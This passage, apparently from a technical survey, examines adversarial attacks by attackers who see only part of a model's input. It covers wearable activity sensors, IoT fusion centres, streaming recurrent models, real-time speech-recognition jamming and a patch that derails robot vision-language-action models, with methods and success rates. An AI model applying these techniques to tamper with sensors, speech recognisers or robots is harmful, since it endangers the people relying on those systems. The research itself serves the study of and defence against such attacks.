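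Tsunoda lists 24 of the 810 attacks as highly successful, with success rates between 70.5 and 99.7 per cent. The attacker controlled the centre block in 18 of them and the block directly above or below it in the other six. Ten start from a 1, a thin digit with most of its ink in the middle column, where a few extra strokes can turn it into another digit. None start from an 8 or end in a 1, probably because either would mean erasing ink from several blocks at once.

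Tsunoda gives two reasons why the centre block works so well: its pixels give the attacker enough information, and they have a large influence on the classifier. The experiment cannot separate these reasons because the attacker always reads and writes the same block. Training a single fixed replacement for each block, which the attacker would insert without looking at the image, could separate them. If the fixed replacement turned a 1 into a 7 almost as often as the original attack, reading the block would add little. Attacks on the corners would be unlikely to work either way, since a 1 leaves them blank and the network still receives the stroke in the middle.

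### Victims with no complete recordings

Complete training examples give an attacker a considerable advantage, but someone who breaks into a device on another person's ankle will usually have no recording of that person's wrist movements. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata, also at Osaka University, studied this harder case in the wearable-sensor experiment, *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*.

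The experiments used MHealth, a public set of recordings in which ten people perform twelve activities, from standing and lying down to cycling and jumping. The chest device supplies five channels, three for acceleration and two for the heart's electrical activity. The ankle and wrist devices supply nine channels each. The classifier receives 500 consecutive readings from every channel, so an attacker who controls the ankle device sees 9 of the 23 channels, or 4,500 of the 11,500 numbers in each input.

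The target is an LSTM recurrent network that the researchers trained on data from eight people. The other two, subjects 9 and 10, are the victims. Without an attack, the network correctly identifies at least 93 per cent of the cases of each activity.

Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata also trained networks that used only one device. The chest network recognised 48 per cent of the cases of standing and 54 per cent of sitting, and the wrist network recognised 53 per cent of walking. The ankle network recognised at least 88 per cent of the cases of every activity. The attacker in this experiment has compromised the ankle device, the most informative of the three that the full network uses. This probably helps the attacker because ankle readings indicate a lot about what the rest of the body is doing and also strongly influence the full network's decision.

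### An estimator that works only in training

The attacker knows the target network completely and can record the victims' ankle readings, but has never seen their chest or wrist readings. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains an estimator $S$ on complete recordings of other people.
2. The attacker runs $S$ on the victims' ankle recordings. This gives complete inputs in which the ankle readings are real and the rest are artificial.
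3. The attacker trains a perturbation generator $G$ on these inputs. $G$ outputs a change to the ankle readings, the target network classifies the altered input, and the attacker adjusts $G$ to make the desired activity more likely.
4. During the attack, $G$ receives the victim's current ankle readings and outputs a perturbation, which the attacker adds before the device sends its data to the server.

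In the last step, the server combines the altered ankle readings with the victim's real chest and wrist readings, which the attacker neither sees nor estimates at that point. A bad estimate harms the attack earlier, by training $G$ on body movements that the victim does not make.

The researchers trained $S$ as a conditional GAN. The estimator outputs all 23 channels, leaving the ankle channels unchanged. The discriminator receives all the channels together, so it can reject a wrist movement that is realistic by itself but doesn't fit the stride. The estimator and discriminator both contain LSTM layers.

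In step 3, the attacker looks for the generator that solves

$$\min_{G}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_{\text{obs}} + G(x_{\text{obs}}),\; S(x_{\text{obs}})),\; C\big)\Big]$$

where $f$ is the target network, $C$ is the activity the attacker wants it to report, and $\ell$ is small when the network reports $C$. The average runs over the victims' ankle recordings. The researchers set the limit $\varepsilon$ to 0.3 and passed through the training data once.

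As described, $S$ receives the ankle readings and no random numbers, so the same ankle readings always produce the same estimate. A generator $G$ flexible enough to treat every recording separately would therefore learn the plug-in attack, computed in advance. With many true chest and wrist readings to train on, it would approach the expected-loss attack instead.

Even if $S$ is right on average, the attack is therefore weaker, because the generator never learns that one ankle movement can accompany several different wrist movements. An estimator that also took random numbers as input could provide some of that variety. The loss may be modest in practice, because a real generator has to find perturbations that suit many similar recordings, which already makes it rely less on one exact estimate.

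The attacker could also do without the estimator. Anyone who can train $S$ already has complete recordings of other people and could train $G$ on those directly, much as Tsunoda did with digits. Using the estimator has the advantage of training $G$ on the victims' own way of moving. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata did not compare the two methods, so their experiment shows how the attack depends on the quality of the estimator, but not whether an attacker with these recordings should build one.

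### What a worse estimator costs

The researchers compared three attackers. One trained $G$ on the victims' true chest and wrist readings, which a real attacker would not have. The other two used estimators, one trained on data from five people and the other on data from three. All three attackers saw only the ankle readings during the attack. Each tried to make the network classify each of the twelve activities as each of the other eleven, and the researchers measured the share of time in which the network output the attacker's chosen activity.

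With true training values, every attempt to turn arm raising into knee bending succeeded. Turning jogging into running was much harder, although the two activities are similar. Even the least successful combination worked more than half the time.

An estimator trained on fewer people made larger errors. For each moment, the researchers added up the squared errors of the estimated channels, and then averaged the result over time. Across the twelve activities this error averaged 22.3 with five people and 30.1 with three, an increase of about a third. It grew most for vigorous movements:

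| Activity | Error with five people | Error with three people | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 25.57 | 28.18 | 10% |
| Walking | 21.75 | 25.38 | 17% |
| Raising the arms | 22.30 | 28.54 | 28% |
| Jogging | 22.71 | 35.52 | 56% |
| Running | 20.00 | 35.61 | 78% |

People probably differ more in how they run than in how they stand, so a small group is a worse guide to how a stranger runs than to how they stand. Which people are in the group may matter as well as how many, and one estimator per group size is not enough to tell these effects apart.

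The attacks became less successful as the errors grew, but the drop was very uneven. When the estimator was trained on three people, most attempts to make arm raising look like jogging or jumping failed, but attempts to make it look like walking still had a high success rate.

The total error is a rough guide to how useful an estimate is, because it combines errors in heart signals, acceleration, rotation and magnetic field into one number, regardless of which one determines the result. Training also rewarded $S$ for realistic recordings, but a realistic wrist movement may still be far from the one the victim made.

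The researchers did not report results for a clairvoyant attack or for a fixed perturbation of the ankle readings. We therefore cannot tell how much success the attacker loses because the chest and wrist sensors are hidden, or how much the attacker gains by reading the ankle sensor.

The attacker trains $G$ on ankle recordings of subjects 9 and 10, and the researchers measure success on the same two people. They don't mention setting aside any recordings for the test. If the test reused training recordings, the success rates would be somewhat too high to represent attacks on a victim who keeps moving in new ways. However, the attacker trains $G$ in a single pass through the data, which gives it little opportunity to memorise the recordings.

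### Attacks that lean on the hidden sensors

To find out why some attacks tolerated poor estimates, the researchers used integrated gradients, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs. The contribution of input $i$ to the score $f_C$ for activity $C$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_C\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $x'$ is a neutral baseline input, for example all zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and collects the gradient for each value along the way. The contributions of all the inputs add up to $f_C(x) - f_C(x')$, the total change in the score.

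How the score combines two inputs determines whether an attacker who changes one also changes the contribution of the other. With a baseline of zero, if the score is $x_1 + x_2$, the contributions are $x_1$ and $x_2$, so raising $x_1$ raises only the contribution of $x_1$. If the score is $x_1 x_2$, each input contributes $x_1 x_2 / 2$, so changing $x_1$ also changes the contribution of $x_2$. An attacker who does not know the sign of $x_2$ cannot tell whether that contribution will go up or down.

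On unaltered recordings, the target network used data from more than one device to recognise every activity. For standing, it relied mainly on one magnetic channel from the ankle and three channels from the wrist. The attacks produced very different patterns from those of genuine examples. A recording that the network mistook for walking did not resemble real walking, because $G$ was trained only to lower the loss, which did not require realistic ankle readings.

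In some attacks, the untouched chest and wrist channels contributed much of the score for the false activity. The attacker had shifted the ankle readings into a range where the victim's actual wrist readings raised that score. To do this, the attacker needs a good estimate of the wrist readings. When the attacker with the poorest estimator caused arm raising to be classified as walking, the ankle channels contributed most. The attacker knows the ankle readings exactly and can increase their contribution whatever the wrist readings are.

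The comparison between walking and jogging supports this explanation. The victim was raising their arms in both cases, so the hidden readings were the same and the estimator made the same errors. Those errors cannot explain why the attack towards walking still worked and the one towards jogging failed. The attacks differed in the activity they aimed at, and so in how the network weighed the ankle against the other devices. In the formula for small uncertainties, the matrix $H$ must have been smaller, or at least less harmful, for walking than for jogging.

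Still, only four attacks illustrate this. All four start from arm raising, and just one used a poor estimator. A more direct test would keep the perturbation but replace the victim's chest and wrist readings with readings from another moment. An attack that works through the ankle alone should still work after the swap, while one that depends on the hidden sensors should often fail.

### The same attack from the wrist and the chest

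The 2022 experiment tested only the ankle device. Kurniawan, Ohsita and colleagues (2023) compromised each of the three devices in turn in *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models*, a study of how to identify the device an attacker has used. They attacked the same two people's MHealth recordings, but the attacker trained $G$ on complete recordings of the other eight people, so there was no estimator.

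The table gives the average success over all 132 combinations of true and false activity, and the number of combinations in which no attack succeeded. For comparison, the last column gives the average share of each activity that the single-device networks found in 2022.

| Compromised device | Channels | Average success | Combinations with no success | Recognition with this device alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
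| Ankle | 9 | 83% | 17 | 97% |
| Wrist | 9 | 53% | 48 | 92% |
| Chest | 5 | 43% | 64 | 84% |

The ankle and wrist devices have the same number of channels, yet the ankle gives the attacker far more power. The devices that give the attacker more power are also the ones that recognise activities better by themselves. Three devices are too few to establish a rule, but it would be safer for an operator to assume that the best sensor is also the most dangerous one to lose to an attacker.

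The ankle attacks also show that an attacker can do well without training on data from the victims. None of these two people's movements were in $G$'s training data, yet its attacks succeeded 83 per cent of the time on average. The estimator in the earlier experiment may still have been necessary, because the two experiments differed in several other ways. For the ankle attacks, Kurniawan and colleagues attacked a modified network that can leave out chosen sensors, trained $G$ for 25 passes instead of one, and counted an attack as successful if the score for the false activity exceeded 0.60.

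These changes reversed some individual results. In 2022, the attacker with true training values always turned arm raising into knee bending but had trouble turning jogging into running. In 2023, the first attack never succeeded and the second always did. The activities and the compromised device were the same, so the difficulty of an attack evidently depends more on the particular networks and how they were trained than on the two activities. Walking may have been an easy target for an attacker with poor estimates only because of the particular network attacked.

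### Guessing the decision instead of the readings

An attacker may be able to predict a system's decision without estimating the hidden readings. *Adversarial Machine Learning based Partial-model Attack in IoT* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) considers sensing devices that report to a fusion centre, which combines their readings into a yes-or-no decision. The attacker controls some of the devices and knows the centre's past decisions, but not how it makes them. The attacker trains a neural network on these past cases to predict the decision from the compromised devices' readings alone. The network estimates one yes-or-no answer, whereas the wearable attack had to fill in thousands of numbers.

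The attacker doesn't interfere every time. The prediction network gives each possible decision $i$ a confidence

$$\sigma(z_i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is its raw score for that decision. The larger of the two confidences always lies between 0.5 and 1. Luo and colleagues want the attacker to act when this value is low, on the grounds that the other devices may then be uncertain too and the decision easier to overturn. At other times the compromised devices send their true readings, which makes them harder to detect. One passage gives the opposite rule, to attack when confidence is above the threshold, but most of their reasoning fits the first version.

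A simulation with 20 devices tested the idea. Its 10,000 samples came from two bell-shaped distributions, one for each decision, with averages and spreads that varied from device to device. The attacker learned from the first 2,000 samples. The fusion centre used a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin.

With 8 of the 20 devices and a confidence threshold of 0.7, the attacker overturned the decision in 83 per cent of attempts. At a threshold of 0.75 the rate was 72 per cent, and it approached 100 per cent as the attacker took over more devices. Thresholds near 0.5 worked less well because the attacker then acts only when its prediction is little better than chance, and may push the decision in the direction it was already going. Thresholds above 0.8 also worked badly, which Luo and colleagues attribute to attacking when the other devices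 are too certain to overrule.

The 83 per cent success rate covers only the occasions when the attacker chose to act. An attacker who waits for good opportunities can have a high success rate and still change few decisions, so the figure is hard to compare with the wearable experiments, where the attacker tried to change every input.

The attacker may also be unable to recognise those opportunities. If the devices' errors are independent, the attacker cannot use unclear readings on eight devices to infer how clear the other twelve are. The proposed mechanism depends on a disturbance that affects many devices at once, such as bad weather or radio interference. Real sensor networks often have such disturbances, but a simulation would have to include them deliberately.

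The yes-or-no decision also makes the attacker's task easier. If the fusion centre adds up weighted readings, as a linear classifier does, an attacker who knows the likely decision can choose which way to push. The activity classifier has twelve possible answers and combines its sensors in a more complicated way, so an attacker who wants a particular answer needs to know more about the hidden readings.

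### Unknown models and unfamiliar bodies

The wearable attack requires white-box access because the attacker needs the target network to train $G$. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata suggest that an attacker could obtain an openly published model or reconstruct a private one from its outputs. They acknowledge that a reconstructed model would contain errors, and that the attacker's copy could become outdated if the operator updates the model. Either problem would add to the estimator's errors.

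Sah and Ghasemzadeh, in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020), studied a related problem with the same recordings. Their attacker has complete access to one wearable system and tries to use perturbations made for it against another, but can read all the sensors. Zhang's attacks on traffic forecasting come closer to combining transfer between models with unseen sensors. In that work, attackers with a substitute model lost no effectiveness by interpolating the unseen sensors. An attack on wearable devices would probably lose more, because ankle readings predict wrist readings much less accurately than one road sensor's readings predict the next's.

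Later work has extended parts of the experiment but not repeated all of it. Kurniawan's doctoral thesis, *Network Forensics of Ransomware and Sensor Integrity in Machine Learning* (2024), presents the 2022 results again and leaves other datasets and target models to future research. *GENADA* (2026) trains perturbation generators against recurrent, convolutional and transformer classifiers on several sets of time series, but it mainly aims to avoid computing new gradients for each perturbation, not to cope with hidden sensors. A direct extension would combine that range of targets with an attacker who sees only some of the channels. Such an attacker is realistic. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) calls partial control of the sensors the most practical setting for attacks on power grids.

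The MHealth recordings may also make the attacker's task unusually easy, because all ten participants wore the same devices in the same places and performed the same activities. An estimator trained on some of them therefore learns patterns that largely apply to the others. The researchers also cut the recordings into overlapping windows that share most of their readings with their neighbours, so the data vary less than the number of windows suggests.

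A victim outside such a group might walk with a limp, push a pram or wear the wrist device on the other arm. Their ankle readings could resemble the attacker's data while their wrist readings matched nothing in it. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata expect attacks to become harder when the victim differs greatly from what the attacker has learned. Training on three people instead of five made the estimates noticeably worse, even among volunteers who all followed the same instructions.

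## Predicting the part of a signal that has not yet arrived

In the wearable experiments, the wrist readings already existed when the attacker chose a perturbation, but the attacker could not see them. When an attacker interferes with live speech or a running camera, the missing values do not exist yet. The attacker also cannot change earlier values, because the model has already received them.

*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes this tradeoff for an attack on a spoken word. The longer the attacker waits, the more of the word they hear but the less of it they can still alter, from the whole word at the start to nothing at the end.

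The attacker's position also affects how much of the signal is hidden at any moment. An attacker who controls a sensor can read each value before passing it on, so only later values are unknown, but one who plays noise through a loudspeaker has to choose the noise before hearing the speech it will cover.

### Copying an attack that hears the whole word

Gong and colleagues studied the loudspeaker case using a neural network that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "yes", "stop" and "left", in one-second recordings. The attacker does not know how the network works but can send it any number of recordings and see its confidence score for each answer. The attack is untargeted and consists of five bursts of noise, each a hundredth of a second long. The attacker only has to decide when to play them.

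At time $t$, the perturbation is

$$r_t = g(x_1, \dots, x_{t-d-1})$$

where $g$ is the perturbation generator and $d$ is the delay caused by processing and playing the sound. Training $g$ by trial and error is difficult because the attacker learns whether the attack worked only once the word is over. The network's opinion of half a word is too unreliable to guide the training in the meantime.

Gong and colleagues therefore trained the generator to imitate an "expert", an attack that has the whole recording. The expert keeps a set of candidate timings, combines them into new ones, and retains those that most reduce the network's confidence in the correct word. The generator receives only the beginning of the recording and learns to output the expert's five timings. During an attack, it updates these timings every hundredth of a second and plays each burst when its predicted time arrives.

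With the loudest noise, the generator changed the network's answer in 43.5 per cent of recordings, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best expert. At most other volumes, its success rate was 30 to 50 per cent of the expert's.

The timing errors suggest that this gap comes mainly from imperfect imitation of the expert, rather than from the generator's lack of access to future audio. Its bursts were on average 0.1135 seconds away from the expert's choice, and giving it the entire recording before it answered reduced this only to 0.1091 seconds. The expert is hard to copy because its search is partly random and can give different timings for the same recording. Training also minimised the squared error, so where several timings work well the generator may output their average, as with the wrist that may be swinging either way.

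### Planning for a model with memory

Unlike the command recogniser, which produces one output per recording, many systems that process a stream must produce outputs continuously. Joe and colleagues attack recurrent networks that produce an output at every time step, such as a steering angle for each camera frame. Their attacker has white-box access and sees each input as it arrives, but can alter only the current one.

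Altering the current input also changes the network's memory, which affects all its later outputs. The attacker therefore has to solve

$$\delta_t = \arg\min_{\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon}\; \underbrace{\ell(x_t, \delta_t, h_t)}_{\text{current}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \ell(x_i, \delta_i, h_i)}_{\text{future}}$$

where $h_i$ is the network's memory at step $i$, $T$ is the last step, and $\ell$ is small when the network gives the output the attacker wants. The attacker can calculate the first term but not the second, which depends on inputs that have not arrived.

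A greedy attack ignores the future term. To see how this hurts the attack, suppose a model keeps a running score, $s_t = 0.8\,s_{t-1} + x_t + \delta_t$, and outputs "yes" whenever the score is above zero. The score starts at zero, the current input is 0, and each perturbation must be between −1 and 1. The attacker wants a "yes" now and a "no" at the next step.

A greedy attacker pushes as hard as possible and raises the score to 1. At the next step 0.8 of that score remains, so the largest downward push produces a "no" only if the next input is below 0.2. An attacker who plans ahead raises the score to 0.1, which is enough for the "yes". The largest downward push then produces a "no" as long as the next input is below 0.92. This attacker needs only a rough idea of the next input. If the inputs usually lie between 0 and 0.9, predicting the exact value would not help.

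The Predictive Attack that Joe and colleagues propose fills in the future term with an estimator $Q$, a model trained on recorded streams to predict the next input from those so far. Running $Q$ repeatedly gives a possible continuation of the stream. The number of steps it covers, $K$, is called the lookahead. The attacker then minimises

$$\ell(x_t, \delta_t, h_t) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+K} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(x_i, \delta_i, h_i)\big]$$

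which is the expected-loss attack applied to time. At each step the attack proceeds as follows:

1. The estimator generates possible values for the next $K$ inputs.
2. The attacker runs the target network over the current input and these imagined ones, and uses the gradients to adjust the perturbations for all of them together. Joe and colleagues allowed up to 100 rounds of adjustment.
3. The attacker adds the first perturbation to the real current input and discards the others.
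4. When the next real input arrives, the attacker starts again.

The discarded perturbations represent what the attacker expects to do later. Without them, the attacker would choose the current perturbation as if the attack were about to stop.

An attacker gains little from planning ahead when the model uses only the last $w$ inputs and $w$ is small, because each perturbation can affect at most $w$ outputs. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) reports that models with smaller windows were more robust in tests with a greedy attack that alters only the newest input.

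### How much an accurate prediction is worth

Joe and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets. The last two models in the table output numbers, so they are not classifiers.

| Dataset | What the model does at each step | Steps | Performance without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Decides whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, from one column of pixels at a time | 28 | 96% accuracy |
| FashionMNIST | Identifies one of ten kinds of clothing in the same way | 28 | 71% accuracy |
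| Mortality | Predicts whether a hospital patient will die, from hourly records | 48 | 0.86 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
| User | Identifies which of 22 people is walking, from acceleration | 50 | 61% accuracy |
| Udacity | Chooses a steering angle from camera images | 20 | Mean squared error of 0.05 |
| Energy | Predicts a building's electricity use from weather sensors | 50 | Mean squared error of 0.01 |

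The attacker chose a sequence of target outputs that changed over time. For the classifiers, success was the share of steps at which the model gave the target output. At the largest perturbation size tested on each dataset, Predictive Attack averaged 98 per cent of the clairvoyant attack's success and 138 per cent of the greedy attack's.

The attack worked well even without accurate predictions. In a variant called IID Attack, Joe and colleagues replaced the predicted inputs with past ones chosen at random, regardless of what had just happened. This variant still achieved 93 per cent of Predictive Attack's performance.

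If these averages are scaled so that the clairvoyant attack scores 100, Predictive Attack scores 98, IID Attack about 91 and the greedy attack about 71. Combining averages this way is only approximate, but it suggests that planning with random inputs closes about two thirds of the gap between the greedy and clairvoyant attacks, and accurate prediction closes about another quarter. Most of the benefit comes from knowing how the network's memory works, as in the running-score example, where a rough idea of the next input was enough.

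IID Attack came closest to Predictive Attack on the Mortality data. Joe and colleagues suspect that the Mortality model relies heavily on its memory, since a patient's condition may depend more on what happened several hours ago than on the latest record.

These results come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker can calculate how each perturbation will change the memory. When Joe and colleagues gave the attacker a substitute network with the same architecture but different parameters, success in the classification tasks fell to 63 per cent of the white-box level on average. On the User data, it fell from 0.54 to 0.21.

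### Looking too far ahead and predicting badly

A longer lookahead lets the attacker account for more of the network's later behaviour, but the predicted inputs become less certain because the estimator builds each prediction on earlier ones. Joe and colleagues found that success was highest at an intermediate value of $K$. They attribute the decline at larger values to the estimator's incorrect predictions, which lead to incorrect perturbations.

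They also deliberately made the predictions worse by having the attacker use $0.6x + 0.4e$ in place of each predicted input $x$, where $e$ is random noise spread evenly over the range of possible inputs. The first four rows of the table show the share of steps with the target output.

| Dataset | Lookahead | Original predictions | Spoiled predictions | Greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
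| FashionMNIST | 8 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Mortality | 32 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| User | 10 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Udacity (error, lower is better for the attacker) | 16 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Joe and colleagues conclude that even with poor predictions, Predictive Attack beats the greedy attack, which ignores future inputs. Their results support this on four of the five datasets, but on the User data success fell from 0.34 to 0.25, below the greedy attack's 0.28.

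Even with good predictions, the User attack had improved on the greedy attack by only 0.06, so worse predictions could remove only a small advantage. The type of error may also matter. Because inputs range from 0 to 1, the added noise pulls every prediction towards the middle of the range. It also adds jitter that a walking person would not produce. Random past inputs may be worse guesses about the next moment, but they are real movements. An attacker with a poor estimator might therefore do better with old recordings than with the estimator's predictions, although the published results do not compare the two directly.

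On the Mortality data, Joe and colleagues tested an attacker who did not know the network's parameters, using the same perturbation size and lookahead. Success fell from 0.85 to 0.75, twice the drop caused by spoiling the attacker's predictions. For this model, keeping the parameters secret protected the defender more than making the stream harder to predict.

### When the calculation takes too long

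A prediction is useful only if the attacker can act on it in time. Joe and colleagues measured how long Predictive Attack takes to reach 90 per cent of its full effect. On the Mortality data it needed 0.03 seconds per step, well within the hour between records. On the driving data it needed 0.25 seconds, but a camera usually delivers a new frame about every 0.03 seconds, so the attack on steering was about eight times too slow to run live. Joe and colleagues expect that special hardware or a smaller estimator could speed it up.

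In *ROOM*, Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues (2022) shorten the search by doing part of it in advance. They choose a true class and a target class, calculate perturbations for a set of sample images, and keep the one most similar to the others. When a new image arrives, projected gradient descent starts from that stored perturbation and needs fewer rounds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the method succeeded 60 per cent of the time at 200 images a second. The ordinary attack reached the same success rate only at 1.4 images a second.

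This method starts only once the image has arrived, so it saves time but doesn't predict anything. The stored perturbation suits only one pair of classes, so the attacker must know beforehand what kind of image to expect. On the hardware that Guesmi and colleagues used, the method processed 16 larger photographs from the ImageNet collection a second at the same success rate, which is still too slow for ordinary video.

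Imitation is attractive despite its weaker results because a trained generator needs no search. When Joe and colleagues rebuilt the imitation attack and tried only to corrupt the last output of a sequence, it reached 24 to 94 per cent of its expert's performance, depending on the test. Predictive Attack reached 88 to 100 per cent but had to run a new gradient search for every input.

### Forecasting the perturbation instead of the speech

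An attacker has even less time with sound, since a recording contains at least 16,000 values a second. Chiquier and colleagues wanted to protect people from microphones that transcribe their conversations without permission. The "attacker" here is the speaker, who plays a quiet noise that stops speech recognition software from working but lets people in the room talk normally.

Chiquier and colleagues' generator forecasts the perturbation directly from past speech. They considered it infeasible to generate the coming speech first and then calculate a perturbation for it, because a sentence can continue in too many ways. The generator uses the last 2 seconds of speech to produce half a second of sound, to be played 0.5 seconds later. The calculation takes 0.014 seconds, which leaves the rest of the delay for recording and playback. As with other perturbation generators, training favours noise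 that works against many possible continuations.

The target is a speech recogniser, which is not strictly a classifier because it outputs text of any length. The usual measure of its performance is the word error rate, the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Added words can push the rate above 100 per cent. Chiquier and colleagues trained the generator against a recogniser called DeepSpeech, then tested the same sounds on another, Wav2Vec2.

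| Sound added to the speech | Word error rate, DeepSpeech | Word error rate, Wav2Vec2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| White noise at the same volume | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| White noise with 12.5 times the amplitude | 47.1% | 70.3% |
| Gradient attack on speech already heard, played late | 20.5% | 44.4% |
| Forecast perturbation | 80.2% | 28.0% |
| Gradient attack that hears everything | 100.9% | 94.5% |

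The late gradient attack shows how quickly a perturbation goes out of date. Chiquier and colleagues ignored the computation time of more than three seconds, so the attack would do worse in a real conversation than in their test.

The forecast perturbation worked much less well on Wav2Vec2. The two gradient attacks had an advantage because they used Wav2Vec2's own gradients, while the generator had been trained only on DeepSpeech. This seriously limits its use for privacy, since a speaker who wants to block eavesdroppers will rarely know what software the eavesdroppers use.

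To test whether the generator adapts to the incoming speech, Chiquier and colleagues played each perturbation over a different speaker's recording. The error rate on DeepSpeech fell from 80.2 to 35.0 per cent, so more than half of the effect depends on matching the perturbation to the speech. A universal perturbation, designed to work on any recording, might have done better than these swapped ones, so the benefit of adapting could be smaller than this test suggests.

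The attack also depends on timing. When the researchers delayed the output of a generator trained to act without delay, the error rate fell by more than the shorter playing time could explain. Long words were generally easier to disrupt than short ones. The software could hardly recognise "remembered" during the attack, while "held" and "often" were unaffected. Chiquier and colleagues suggest that longer words have more structure that the generator can predict once the word has begun.

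The gradient attack with access to the whole signal stops after a fixed number of rounds, so it is not a true upper limit. When the researchers put a noise-removing filter in front of DeepSpeech and retrained the generator to account for it, the forecast perturbation caused a word error rate of 47.0 per cent, compared with 28.0 per cent for the gradient attack.

### Letting a language model guess the next words

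The words of a sentence are easier to predict than its sound, so *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to help the generator. The attacker records one to four seconds of speech and transcribes it. The language model, Llama 3 8B, then continues the transcript by up to 15 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The generator takes the recording, the transcript and the predicted continuation, and produces a perturbation for a three-second stretch of the coming speech.

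Xie and colleagues attacked a version of Wav2Vec 2.0, limiting the perturbation to a hundredth of the speech's energy. At best, the attack raised the word error rate from 2.05 to 35.6 per cent, about three times the rate they got with their reconstruction of Chiquier and colleagues' generator. The perturbation covers only three seconds, so words outside that stretch lower the overall rate. The 35.6 per cent cannot be compared directly with the 80.2 per cent on DeepSpeech, because DeepSpeech is a different recogniser and the perturbation in that test covered almost the whole recording.

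The predicted words give the generator knowledge of how people usually continue a sentence, which the language model learned from far more text than the generator's training recordings contain. With enough training, a generator that receives only sound could in principle learn this too. The predicted words contain no new information about the speaker, since the language model derives them entirely from what the attacker has already heard.

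Removing the text reduced the word error rate by up to 20 percentage points. Xie and colleagues attribute this to anticipating the coming words, but the comparison removes the transcript of the earlier speech along with the prediction. Some of the benefit may come from giving the generator a clean transcript. Testing a version with the transcript but no prediction would show how much the prediction contributes.

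The full calculation takes about 0.6 seconds on average, which is fast enough for live speech. With no delay between listening and playing, the attack also beat a gradient attack that had the whole recording. But a live attacker could not avoid some delay, and the result shows that the gradient attack performed well below its potential.

Xie and colleagues' generator still outputs the perturbation directly and uses the predicted words only as a clue. It does not generate the speech itself, which Chiquier and colleagues had ruled out. A wrong guess can do less harm than in a plug-in attack, because the generator can learn during training how much weight to give the language model's predictions.

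### One sound for anything the speaker may say

The attacker in *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) plays a sound lasting about a second just before the speech begins, without predicting any of it. The same sound has to work for any speaker and any words. In the trade-off that Gong and colleagues describe, this attacker acts at the very start and has heard nothing.

Liu and colleagues tested 13 openly available speech recognisers. One form of the attack inserts a phrase of the attacker's choice before the transcript of the real speech, and it worked 97.6 per cent of the time on average. Another replaces the whole transcript with the attacker's text, and it worked 93.4 per cent of the time. When the researchers played the sounds through a loudspeaker in a room, the success rates were 91.5 and 89.5 per cent respectively. A third form, which aims only to spoil the transcript, produced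 118 errors for every 100 words spoken.

These results are better than those of the attacks that listen first, but the attacker has more freedom. The sound plays alone for a second before the speech, and Liu and colleagues shape it to resemble everyday noises such as a notification tone or a car horn. The generators of Chiquier and Xie have to hide a much quieter sound beneath a voice. A sound played before the speech also has to reach the software when it starts processing, so it doesn't help an attacker who arrives in the middle of a conversation.

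An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the rest of a signal if the model reacts strongly to its start. Forcing one fixed transcript is also unusually easy for an attacker who cannot see ahead, because the target output doesn't depend on the speech still to come. To change a single word in the middle of an unknown sentence, the attacker would still have to know when that word would be spoken.

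### Watching a robot for its first few frames

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, the attacker briefly observes a robot and then uses a fixed patch. In the tests, the attacker saw the first 10 to 40 camera frames of a run, along with the robot's positions and movements. The target outputs movements, so it is not a classifier.

Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had tried a similar idea on programs that play video games and control simulated vehicles and robots. They averaged the gradients from the first few frames and applied the resulting perturbation to all later ones. In the table-tennis game Pong, ten frames were enough for a strong attack. In the racing game Enduro, 160 frames worked better than 10 or 60, probably because the scenery changes during a race, while Pong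 looks much the same throughout.

The robot attack places its patch where the model's attention is strongest in the last frame the attacker has seen, and it does not try to predict later frames either. The patch is meant to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the robot's path. To bend the path, the attacker generates 100 possible straight continuations of the movement in random directions and picks the one that would create the sharpest bend. As in IID Attack, the attacker does not need these random futures to come true.

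The researchers tested the patch on four groups of simulated tasks. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot failed.

| Task group | Maximum steps | 10 frames seen | 20 frames | 30 frames | 40 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 220 | 33.4 | 70.4 | 73.8 | 72.4 |
| Object | 280 | 83.2 | 86.4 | 90.7 | 89.7 |
| Goal | 300 | 47.0 | 60.2 | 72.8 | 71.7 |
| Long | 520 | 71.0 | 73.8 | 86.6 | 89.1 |

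Observing 30 frames was nearly always enough. In the three groups with shorter runs, observing 40 made the attack slightly less effective, which the researchers attribute to having fewer frames left to influence. Three older patch attacks, designed for an attacker who knows the whole run, did much worse when they had only a few observed frames. In the Long group, with ten frames, they caused failures in 12 to 37 per cent of runs.

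The researchers also printed the patch and put it in front of a real robot arm. Over 50 attempts at each of two tasks, the robot's success rate dropped from 72 to 12 per cent on one and from 58 to 8 per cent on the other. The robot failed 28 and 42 per cent of the time without the patch, so the failure rates in the simulations may also include some runs that would have failed anyway.

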